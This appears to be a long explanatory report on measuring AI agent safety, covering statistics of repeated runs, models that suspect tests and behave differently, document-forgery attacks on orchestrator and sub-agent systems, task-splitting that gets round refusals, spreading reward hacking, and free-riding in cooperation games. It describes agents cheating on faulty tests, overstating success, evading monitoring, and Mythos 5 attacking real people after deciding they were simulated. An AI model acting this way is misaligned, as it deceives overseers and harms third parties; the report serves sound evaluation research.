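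Language models don't give the same answer every time, so testers often run each scenario more than once. But five runs of one scenario are not five independent pieces of evidence. If the scenario leads nearly every agent to fail, all five runs will probably fail.

The usual adjustment divides the number of episodes by a figure called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation between runs

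A correlation of 0 means that the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the next, and 1 means that every run of a scenario ends the same way. Suppose a tester runs 132 scenarios five times each, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 660 episodes carry as much information as 220 independent ones. If the risk ratio is 0.62, the 95% margin of error is about 6.4 points, compared with 3.7 if all 660 episodes were independent. A tester who used the smaller margin might wrongly find a 5-point difference between two models convincing.

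Each additional run of the same scenario adds less information than the one before. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs of those 132 scenarios would provide no more information than 264 independent episodes. A tester with a fixed budget usually learns more from writing new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

Scenarios can also be near-copies. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 tasks by hand and had GPT-4o produce variations with different people and settings but the same basic challenge, for a total of 356 tasks. If outcomes within each family of tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the 356 tasks would give about as much information as 130 independent ones. When agents in a simulation talk to one another, the natural unit to count is the whole group. The five guests in the party simulation of Vera and colleagues influenced one another's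 plans, so eight parties with five guests each are closer to eight observations than to forty.

Fortunately, a comparison between two models can be much more precise than either model's rate, provided that both run the same scenarios. Imagine that two agents each run 100 different scenarios once. The weaker is unsafe in 60 and the stronger in 50. If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, the difference is 10 points with a margin of about 14, which could easily be chance. But now look at the scenarios one at a time:

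| | Stronger agent unsafe | Stronger agent safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker agent unsafe** | 48 | 12 |
| **Weaker agent safe** | 2 | 38 |

The agents differed in only 14 scenarios, and the weaker one was at fault in 12 of them. In the other 86, both agents did the same thing, which reflects how hard the scenarios were. A paired comparison separates the effect of that difficulty from the difference between the agents. The difference is still 10 points, but the margin of error falls to about 7.

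Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their models with the Mann-Whitney test, which treats all observations as independent and doesn't pair them. Ignoring the families of similar tasks makes the results look more certain than they are, while ignoring the pairing usually makes them look less certain. It isn't clear which effect is larger here, so their weakest significant differences, such as GPT-5's lead over the DeepSeek models, deserve some caution.

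### The choice of scenarios and simulated users

The choice of scenarios can make an unsafe rate high or low, because the overall rate is an average across kinds of scenario, weighted by how many of each the benchmark includes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was unsafe in 30% of Vijayvargiya and colleagues' malicious tasks and 86% of their innocent ones. A benchmark with equal numbers of the two would give a rate of 58%. If nine in ten tasks were innocent, the rate would be 80%, and the share of innocent tasks in most offices is probably higher still.

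Zhou and colleagues sorted their 92 scenarios by how soon they might happen, and the gap between two of their models varied widely:

| Kind of scenario | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already everyday, such as an AI tutor | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Likely soon, such as an AI bank manager | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Unlikely soon but high-stakes, such as control of nuclear weapons | 69% | 53% | 16 points |

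The paper suggests that developers tune larger models for safety mainly on everyday tasks. That would explain why GPT-4-turbo's lead is biggest on those tasks, though chance might also explain some of it, since each group has so few scenarios. The paper also says that larger models tend to be riskier than smaller ones in the more futuristic scenarios, but in these figures GPT-4-turbo's lead over GPT-3.5-turbo shrinks there without reversing.

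Old test scenarios can make a model look safer if its developer has trained it on them. Zhou and colleagues took 39 scenarios from three public collections of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and gave them to GPT-4-turbo, first as single messages and then as full conversations. The model did worse in conversation on the two collections that existed before it came out, but not on the newer one. They suggest that OpenAI may already have trained the model on the older prompts, so the single-message test measured its memory of them as much as its caution. Developers have had more time to train newer models on published tests, which could make those models look safer than older, weaker ones for reasons that won't carry over to new attacks.

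No scenario test measures how often harm happens in ordinary use, because the scenarios include danger by design. The letting agency could estimate this by combining an agent's failure rate in the test with the share of deposits that involve a suspicious change of bank details, which it can get only from its own records. If that share is one in 200, an agent that fails 30% of such cases will make 15 bad payments in every 10,000 deposits, and one that fails 45% will make 22 or 23.

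Rates from real work tend to be far lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstating success in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of evading monitoring in another 2% or so. These behaviours differ from the ones in most scenario tests, and the count includes only severe cases, so these figures don't contradict the higher unsafe rates that many of those tests report, but they do show that it would be misleading to read such rates as forecasts for real work.

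Basing simulations on real conversations can bring them closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes conversations with an existing model, removes details that would identify the users, and uses them to simulate how a new model would behave in the same situations. This should give a better idea of common failures, but not much idea of dangers too rare to appear in the conversations, which are the reason for writing scenarios.

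Simulated users are another source of error. Those used by Zhou and colleagues scored an average of 9.1 out of 10 for believability, about the same as real people. But the researchers defined "believable" for their checkers as consistent with the scenario, and told them to accept a user who behaved unnaturally while attempting a jailbreak. A user can pass that check and still be more patient, explicit or persistent than a real customer. This may matter more for a weak agent, because well-meaning simulated users sometimes supplied a missing fact that kept the agent from acting unsafely, and a real person in a hurry might not.

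When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the simulated user, the rate fell from 0.53 to 0.49 for GPT-4-turbo and from 0.64 to 0.59 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap between the two models barely changed, which would be reassuring if all four numbers weren't identical to those from the change of judge. Zhou and colleagues also caution that simulated users can't fully replace real ones. Even a perfect simulation wouldn't hold everything constant, because the user responds to what the agent says, so two agents in the same scenario soon end up in different conversations.

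### Models that suspect a test

A stronger model is more likely to notice that the tenant, the bank and the £900 are invented. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The ability has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports test awareness rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models, though figures from different tests aren't strictly comparable.

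A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts comparisons if it changes the model's behaviour. For example, a strong model might suspect a test in 40% of episodes and be unsafe in 10% of those and 40% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40%, or 28%. A weaker model that never suspects a test and is unsafe 40% of the time would look 12 percentage points worse, although the two would be equally unsafe in real use.

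Some experiments support this worry. Hobbhahn, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of the test made covert harmful behaviour more common and that adding awareness made it less common. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) comes closest to comparing a stronger model with a weaker one. It used a task built to tempt models into cheating, with and without an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two models therefore doubled, from 23 percentage points to 46. The effect is large, though the test covered only one task and peralice calls the work very tentative.

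Tests may also make a model look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and compared the results with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling the agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that suspects a test may therefore do worse because it is trying to pass a different test from the one it is in.

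Believing that nothing is real can also make a model more reckless. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a deployed model could also mistake real targets for simulated ones.

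Nobody can correct the strong models' rates for evaluation awareness by simply adding a few points, because the size of the effect is unknown even for the models that developers have studied most closely. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The problem is probably small for most older models in this literature, but it is much more serious when comparing a current frontier model with a cheap one.

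### What a sound report of a failure rate contains

Suppose the letting agency tests a cheap model on 100 scenarios, five times each. The agent reaches a payment decision in 300 of the 500 episodes and pays without checking in 120. A sound report would give these counts and both unsafe rates, 40% where harm was possible and 24% overall. It would also say how many of the other 200 episodes were sensible refusals and how many were breakdowns. It would give separate rates for misuse, operational failure and exploitation, with some indication of severity so that readers could distinguish a rude tweet from a lost deposit.

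The report would give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, along with the number of hand-checked episodes and how well the checkers agreed. It would show the raw and corrected rates. The margin of error would account for the repeated runs and uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. If the agency also tested a stronger model, it would use the same 100 scenarios and publish the difference for each scenario.

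The agency would also describe where the scenarios came from and what share of them had a malicious user, so that another agency could reweight the results to match its own customers. A second model would play the tenant in some of the runs. The agency would check how often each agent mentioned being in a test, and would run some scenarios without the most obvious clues that they were tests.

Few studies of agents do all of this, and for a small team the hand-checking alone may be too expensive. The most useful addition after that is a comparison with real use. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of deployed models, and Hsu and Arnesen write that they have begun to track the gap between tests and production directly. On a smaller scale, a member of staff at the letting agency could review a random sample of real deposits each month and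 compare the failures with what the test predicted.

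## Groups that mix stronger and weaker models

The letting agency can't tell how safe a group of agents will be from one agent's failure rate, even if that rate was measured carefully. If the agency uses a strong model for decisions and a cheaper, weaker one for searching, the group might be as safe as the strong model, as unsafe as the weak one, or somewhere in between. To find out, researchers change one member of a group, or how its members work together, and rerun the same test.

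### A strong orchestrator with a weaker reader

In the most direct test, Wang and Mannby studied what happens when a strong model leaves the reading to a weaker one. They wrote 180 fictional facts, each with a question with two possible answers, and put the evidence in a folder of documents. Then they added false documents that supported the wrong answer. The genuine record stayed in the folder, and the false documents carried two signs of forgery, so a careful reader could still answer correctly. A system failed if it answered correctly without the false documents but incorrectly with them.

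At the letting agency, the equivalent would be a false record of a tenant's bank details. The agent that orders payments may detect that the record looks wrong if it reads the files itself, but if it has a cheaper agent look up the details, it receives only that agent's reply.

Wang and Mannby ran the test in Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. In Claude Code, the strong model was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker one was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives the number of failures out of 180.

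| Who read the files | Claude Code, one false document | Claude Code, five false documents | Codex, one false document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, working alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weaker model, working alone | 22 | 136 | 58 |
| Weaker sub-agent, reporting to the strong model | 20 | 75 | 44 |
| Equally strong sub-agent, reporting to the strong model | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Relying on a weaker sub-agent made the system much less safe in all three cases, and the differences are too large to be chance. However, the researchers forced the orchestrator to delegate. In ordinary use it might open some of the files itself, so these failure rates apply only to delegated questions.

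Delegation alone doesn't seem to cause the failures. The same delegation produced no failures in either product when the folder contained no false documents. The system was also about as safe as the strong model working alone when the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator.

The instructions also differed between the conditions. A strong model working alone had to choose between two answers, while an orchestrator typically asked its sub-agent to summarise what the files said. Wang and Mannby describe a control in which the sub-agent received the original question word for word, but they could run it only in a simple test program of their own, and they report no figures for it. Sub-agents as strong as the orchestrator also worked from its instructions and hardly ever failed, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation, though they may have made the task harder for weak sub-agents.

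Three strong models had no failures in 540 trials when they read the files themselves, and 11 failures when they relied on copies of themselves. Five pairings with weaker sub-agents produced 553 failures in 900 trials. Wang and Mannby conclude that failures rise steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker, but their figures don't clearly support this. With Claude Opus 4.6 as orchestrator, GPT-OSS-20B was the worst sub-agent, with 148 failures in 180 trials, while GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older and less capable model, had 118.

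### What the sub-agent's summary loses

In Claude Code, the researchers could read the reports that the sub-agent sent back. When Opus 5 read the five false documents itself, it pointed out a sign of forgery in all 180 trials. Haiku 4.5, as the sub-agent, passed on a sign of forgery in only 96 of its 180 reports. The system failed in 54 (64%) of the 84 trials where the report didn't mention one.

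The system also failed in 21 of the 96 trials where the report did include the warning (22%), compared with 1 of 180 when Opus 5 read the files itself. Opus 5 was therefore part of the problem, because it acted less reliably on a second-hand warning than on one it had found itself. With a single false document, Haiku 4.5 left out the warning even more often, in 125 of 180 reports. But the system failed in 16 of those 125 trials (13%) and in 4 of the other 55 (7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missing warnings seem to explain some of the failures, but not all.

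Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation also removes the occasion to check. With the five false documents, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns using tools when it worked alone and 3.2 when it delegated. They present this as a hypothesis, because delegation changes both how much the orchestrator checks and what it sees. It fits their finding that the false documents had no such effect in a code repository, where checking takes a single search.

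The problem may be easy to reduce. In a smaller test, the system at first failed in 15 of 40 trials. Adding a checking step that made the sub-agent quote the original record cut failures to 3. One that only warned that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1, and telling the orchestrator to read the record itself cut them to 0. Forty trials are too few to show which remedy is best.

Access to the evidence mattered even more in a simulated chain of agents, in which an attacker misled a worker that then reported to a final agent. The final agent saw only this report, so it had no way to discover the worker's mistake. Five models in the final role repeated the mistake in 751 of 757 cases. When they also saw the original record, they made no mistakes in 780 trials.

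### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. The table supports a literal reading of this in only one of three cases, where the system fails about as often as the weaker model does alone (20 failures compared with 22). In Codex the system fails somewhat less often than the weaker model, with 44 failures compared with 58. With five false documents, the system has 75 failures and the weaker model has 136, so the strong model prevents many of the errors that Haiku 4.5 would make alone.

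Delegation moves the system's failure count 90% of the way from the strong model's count to the weaker model's in the first case, 76% in Codex and 55% with five false documents. A more accurate claim would be that the system's failure count falls between those of its members, usually closer to the weaker model's.

Even when the system and the weaker model make a similar number of errors, they mostly get different facts wrong. Of the 22 facts that Haiku 4.5 got wrong when run alone, the system got only 5 wrong, but it also failed on 15 that Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly. Which facts a weak reader gets wrong seems to depend largely on chance, so a tester can't find a system's dangerous cases by running the weaker model alone and listing its mistakes.

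The claim also depends on the strong model being safe without help, which it often wasn't. Wang and Mannby report that strong models made almost no harmful errors (2 in 1,080 trials) when they read the files themselves, but that figure covers only the three cases in the table and one from the test program. With other sets of false documents, the strong model working alone failed on 27 of 180 facts in the test program, 31 in Claude Code, and 99 and 172 in Codex. Across all the tests where the documents carried signs of forgery, strong models working alone failed in 331 of 1,980 trials, or 17%.

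In one test, GPT-5.6-sol failed on 172 of 180 facts without delegating the reading and on all 180 when it delegated. The weakest agent can't explain much of that result, because the strong one failed almost as often without it. In another Codex test, the system never failed, with or without delegation. Wang and Mannby acknowledge this limit, writing that the problem appears only when a careful reader would catch the forgery and the actual reader doesn't.

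Which agent is weakest also depends on the kind of evidence it receives. In a simulation with no files to search, Wang and Mannby gave 18 models either a forged document or another agent's unsupported claim. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol changed a correct answer to a wrong one every time after the document and never after the claim. The rates were 5% after the document and 13% after the claim for Llama 3.3 70B, and 25% and 58% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all 18 models, those that best resisted one kind of evidence tended to be worse at resisting the other. This may be because capable models are better at revising their answers when the evidence changes, which leads them to wrong answers when the evidence is false.

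A single ranking can be misleading, because training a model not to overstep its authority doesn't necessarily make it good at judging documents. Haiku 4.5, for example, was unsafe in only 4% of episodes in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, but it accepted the claim in the five false documents 136 times out of 180.

Research on accuracy also suggests that the weakest model isn't always the worst sub-agent. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave sub-agents the evidence for a task along with the orchestrator's notes, which contained one useful conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one. The sub-agents were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With 32 outdated copies, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 19 percentage points less accurate than with the evidence alone, while the models with 4 billion parameters or more became more accurate.

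The smallest model did about as well with the notes as without them, because it gained as much from the useful note as it lost to the outdated ones. This pattern may be specific to Qwen, since the smallest Llama model did worse with the notes. Without the useful note for comparison, every model tested, including the larger ones, usually followed the outdated conclusion.

Delegation can reduce accuracy even when all the agents are equally strong. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) compared a model that searched the web itself with one that had to hand each search to another copy of itself. On questions about economic growth in 2025, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% to 35% when it delegated. The delegating models, or orchestrators, sometimes added false details to a request or rejected a correct answer because it conflicted with their memory. Sub-agents sometimes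 didn't report that they couldn't open a page, so the orchestrator sent the same request again.

Across 32 combinations of model and task, forced delegation reduced accuracy in 21 and raised it in 10. Wang and Mannby found no loss of accuracy when their folder contained only genuine documents, probably because the facts were easy to find. Their finding that weak models are to blame rather than delegation may not hold for harder searches.

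Using weaker sub-agents sometimes barely reduces a system's performance. *Dr. MAS* (2026) tested a search system in which a top-level model with 7 billion parameters checked the work of two agents with 3 billion parameters each. The system performed almost as well as one in which all three agents used 7-billion-parameter models, and it cost 42% less to run. The test measured performance and did not include attempts to mislead the smaller agents.

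### Where the unsafe agent sits

In most of these comparisons, the weaker agent differs from the stronger one in both ability and safety training. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) came much closer to changing only the safety training. They built groups of four agents from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and replaced one agent with a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The two versions have similar general ability, scoring 77% and 74% on a set of mathematics problems.

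The researchers gave each group 159 harmful requests and measured how often its final answer was harmful. In a chain, a Solver drafted an answer, a Verifier looked for errors, a Corrector fixed them and a Decider gave the final answer. In a hierarchy, three Analysers worked separately and a Synthesiser combined their work.

| Unsafe agent | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None, chain | 18% |
| Solver | 43% |
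| Verifier | 19% |
| Corrector | 21% |
| Decider | 19% |
| None, hierarchy | 20% |
| One of the three Analysers | 23% to 27% |
| Synthesiser | 53% |

The unsafe model gave harmful answers to 73% of the requests when it worked alone. Every group with one unsafe member gave harmful answers less often than that, and an unsafe Verifier or Decider made hardly any difference. A group can therefore be much safer than its least safe member, depending on that member's job. Chen and colleagues ran each arrangement only once, so the small differences between positions mean little, but the large effects of an unsafe Solver or Synthesiser are convincing.

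The effects of those two positions are hard to explain with one rule. The Solver writes the draft that the others work on, which may give it the most influence over the chain. But of the two roles that give the final answer, the Decider and the Synthesiser, only the Synthesiser had a large effect. A deployer would have to test its own arrangement rather than assume that the first or last position is always the most dangerous.

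A group can also be less safe than any of its members. On another set of harmful requests, the ordinary Qwen model complied with 59% alone. A chain made entirely of copies of that model complied with 82%, and a hierarchy with 87%. There was almost no such increase on the first set, where failure means giving a harmful answer, whereas on the second it means complying at all instead of refusing. Some of the extra compliance may therefore have been harmless, but the result still contradicts the idea that a group is never less safe than its weakest member.

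### Splitting a task among specialists

A group of identical agents may be less safe than one of them alone, depending on how they divide the work. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* by giving the same harmful requests to a single agent and to groups. All the agents in a group used the same model, so these groups didn't mix stronger and weaker models. In some groups, an orchestrator gave the whole job to one other agent. In others, it divided the job among two to four specialists that could each perform only certain actions, such as opening web pages or filling in forms.

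The table shows the results for 100 harmful browser tasks. The third column gives each model's highest rate across six ways of organising the orchestrator and its helpers.

| Model | Harmful tasks completed alone | Highest rate in a group | Harmless tasks completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 5% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 93% |
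| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 100% |

The bottom three models all had their highest rates in groups that split the work between two specialists. Qwen3-VL's increase from 9% to 40% is much too large to be chance. The evidence for Llama 70B is weaker because its other five groups completed between 29% and 39% of the harmful tasks, and picking the highest of six results exaggerates the effect.

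Hagag and colleagues argue that splitting a task hides its purpose. A specialist told only to click a button isn't told what the click is for. This can't be the full explanation, because the orchestrator still receives the whole request, and with Qwen3-VL, refusals at the planning stage fell from 82% for the single agent to 23% with two specialists. Hagag and colleagues suggest that an orchestrator breaks up a task without checking whether it is safe, so no agent takes responsibility for the whole task.

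They attribute the difference between models to safety training, and the results for browser tasks mostly support this explanation. Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B completed every harmless task when they worked alone, so ability to use a browser can't explain the difference. GPT-5-mini, a small-tier model, was also nearly as safe as GPT-5.4. But recognising a harmful plan from a small part of it may take general reasoning ability, and GPT-5-mini probably has more of it than the three models at the bottom of the table. A cleaner test would split tasks between two versions of the same model with different safety training, as Chen and colleagues did for their chains.

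GPT-5.4's low rates also depend on counting only completed tasks. Dividing the work still made the model considerably less safe. When its orchestrator gave a detailed plan to a single helper, the group completed 3% of the harmful tasks but took at least one harmful action in another 25%, compared with 3% for the single agent.

On 44 harmful desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 did worse than on browser tasks, completing 11% alone and up to 16% in a group. GPT-5-mini completed 5% alone, a difference of only three tasks from GPT-5.4 alone. It also completed only 20% of the harmless desktop tasks, compared with GPT-5.4's 42%, so it may have seemed safer partly because it was less able to finish tasks.

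No arrangement was safest on every type of task. With GPT-4o on browser tasks, an orchestrator with four specialists completed 31% of the harmful tasks, a chain of specialists 16%, and a group in which the specialists could all pass work to one another 7%. The last group was slightly safer than the single agent, which completed 10%, perhaps because every member could see the full request. On coding tasks, the chain was the least safe, completing 43% of the harmful tasks compared with 9% for the single agent. Its order of design, coding, review and testing resembles ordinary software work, which may make a harmful request look routine to the later agents.

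In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) compared which agents refuse in groups running on GPT-4o and in groups running on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B. On openly harmful requests in one popular software framework, the GPT-4o planner stopped 79% of tasks and its sub-agents stopped 5%. With Qwen3-30B, the planner stopped 43% and the sub-agents stopped 38%. The share of tasks that went ahead without any refusal was almost the same, at 16% with GPT-4o and 15% with Qwen3-30B.

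The sub-agents couldn't always make up for a weak planner. In another framework, Qwen3-30B's planner stopped only 6% of the requests, and 23% went ahead without a refusal, compared with 8% for GPT-4o. In the first framework, 90% of harmful coding tasks went ahead with Qwen3-30B and 81% with GPT-4o. These results suggest that a deployer who uses a small model as the planner may depend heavily on the sub-agents to refuse harmful requests, and that the sub-agents need enough context to recognise them.

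### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also influence one another without any harmful request or false record. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code couldn't pass. The rules told the agents to report the problem and forbade cheating, which meant writing code only to satisfy the test.

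When GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put copies of it in teams that could read a shared record of their teammates' work. In these teams, 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat that the system had accepted.

In the first round, 33% of the agents in these teams cheated, even though the record was still empty and nobody had planted an example of cheating. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a comparison group without it.

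The effect varied between models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. But most of Vaid's 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6-luna, and the agents in a team all used the same model, so the experiments can't show whether a weak agent would lead a strong one to cheat.

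In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models until they often cheated on coding tests, then showed those models' code to other models as examples. The stronger models often copied the cheats, while most of the weaker ones almost never did. With examples from the small model that led to more cheating, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69% to 77%, depending on the number of examples. Llama 3.3 70B didn't copy the cheats at all.

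To copy a cheat, a model must be able to reproduce it and tend to use it. Llama 3.3 70B may not have been able to reproduce it. GPT-5.5 very probably was, but it cheated in less than 1% of its submissions, which suggests that training can prevent the problem in a strong model. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 15% to 17%, far less often than Opus 4.7. These results partly fit the weakest-agent claim, because a small model's cheating spread to much stronger models, but a stronger model was often more likely to copy it.

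Cheating can spread even when a reviewer catches it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the reviewed cheats then cheated. Cheating can also carry over to a new task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared.

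Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. When the record contained one cheat that the system had neither accepted nor rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But in a separate experiment where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept only work that has passed tests the agents can't see.

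## Games of cooperation, where stronger models often do worse

The agents in Vaid's teams all worked for the same operator. Agents that act for different people may have to share a resource, such as a server that can handle a limited number of requests, and each can help its own user by taking more than its share. Economists study such conflicts with simple games, and researchers now have language models play them. Stronger models are usually better than weaker ones at preserving a shared resource, but they are often more selfish in games where selfishness brings an immediate gain.

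### How the games work

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone equally. Suppose seven letting agencies want a shared service that checks bank details for fraud. Each agency's agent has £20 to spend, and every £1 in the fund saves the agencies £1.60 between them. An agent's payoff is:

payoff = money at the start − own contribution + (1.6 × total contributions) / 7

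If all seven agents pay in £20 each, the fund of £140 saves £224, or £32 for each agency. If one agent pays nothing, the fund is £120 and saves each agency £27.43. The agent that paid nothing also keeps its £20, so it ends up with £47.43. It gains £15.43 by free-riding, and each of the others loses £4.57. If nobody pays, each agent keeps its £20.

For each £1 an agent contributes, its own agency gets back only 23p. Contributing therefore always costs the contributor money in a single round, although the group does best when everyone contributes.

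A shared resource works differently, because overuse can destroy it, so even a selfish agent has good reason to preserve it. In the best-known version for language models, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses for good. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, so each can catch 120 tons over 12 months. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and none of them can catch any more.

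### Weaker models empty the lake

The lake comes from GovSim, a simulation in which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen models. The agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. The instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. Two other scenarios, about grazing sheep and polluting a river, used the same arithmetic.

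Only the strongest models of the time kept a resource from running out for 12 months. GPT-4o did so in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet failed in all their runs, which makes this one of the few tests in which a larger model clearly did better than smaller ones from the same developer.

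Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of taking too much. Allowing the agents to talk reduced overuse by 21%. Models that did better in separate tests of forming beliefs about other agents also tended to make the resource last longer (correlation 0.83).

A year later, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with most of the original models and some newer ones. The retested models passed or failed as they had originally. Of the new models, DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake stocked for the full year, while GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month. Each GPT-4o-mini agent caught only 20 tons, a sixth of what it could have caught over the year.

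Several of the weaker models did better when the prompt included one extra sentence, which told the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With it, GPT-4o-mini reached the maximum catch of 120 tons, and three other models that had failed without it, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, also sustained the fish stock for 12 months. Curvo and colleagues present this as a test of moral reasoning, because the sentence prompts an agent to consider what would happen if everybody acted as it did. But the sentence also gives the agent the sustainable limit, so it may have helped mainly because the agent no longer had to calculate that limit.

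Planning can't be the whole explanation, however. Curvo and colleagues also reversed the game, so that agents sharing a house had to remove rubbish before the house became unliveable. The mathematics was the same, yet eight of eleven models succeeded in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishing version. The researchers suggest that models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing, perhaps because their training data contains many household rotas.

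Groups that combined strong and weak models did worse as the number of weak models rose. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent sustained the fishery for the whole year. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first, but cut its catch after the others proposed a limit. With two GPT-4o-mini agents among the five, only one of three runs lasted the year, and with three, the fishery collapsed after a month. The agents couldn't talk until they had fished once, so much of the overfishing had already happened by the time the stronger ones proposed a limit.

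The choice of strong model mattered too. When four GPT-4-turbo agents replaced the four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the fishery lasted less than four months on average, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents had a perfect record. A model that cooperates well with copies of itself may not do so with agents that behave differently.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

The first strong evidence in the other direction came from a public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and the multiplier of 1.6 used above. In every round, each agent also chose between two groups, only one of which allowed members to spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

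The table compares models that reason at length before they answer with models that don't. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
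| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models contributed less in every case, and the two o1 models free-rode in more than half of their decisions. Agents whose cooperation declined were much more likely to explain their choices by arguing that contributing nothing maximised their own payoff. Those whose cooperation grew talked more about the benefit to the group.

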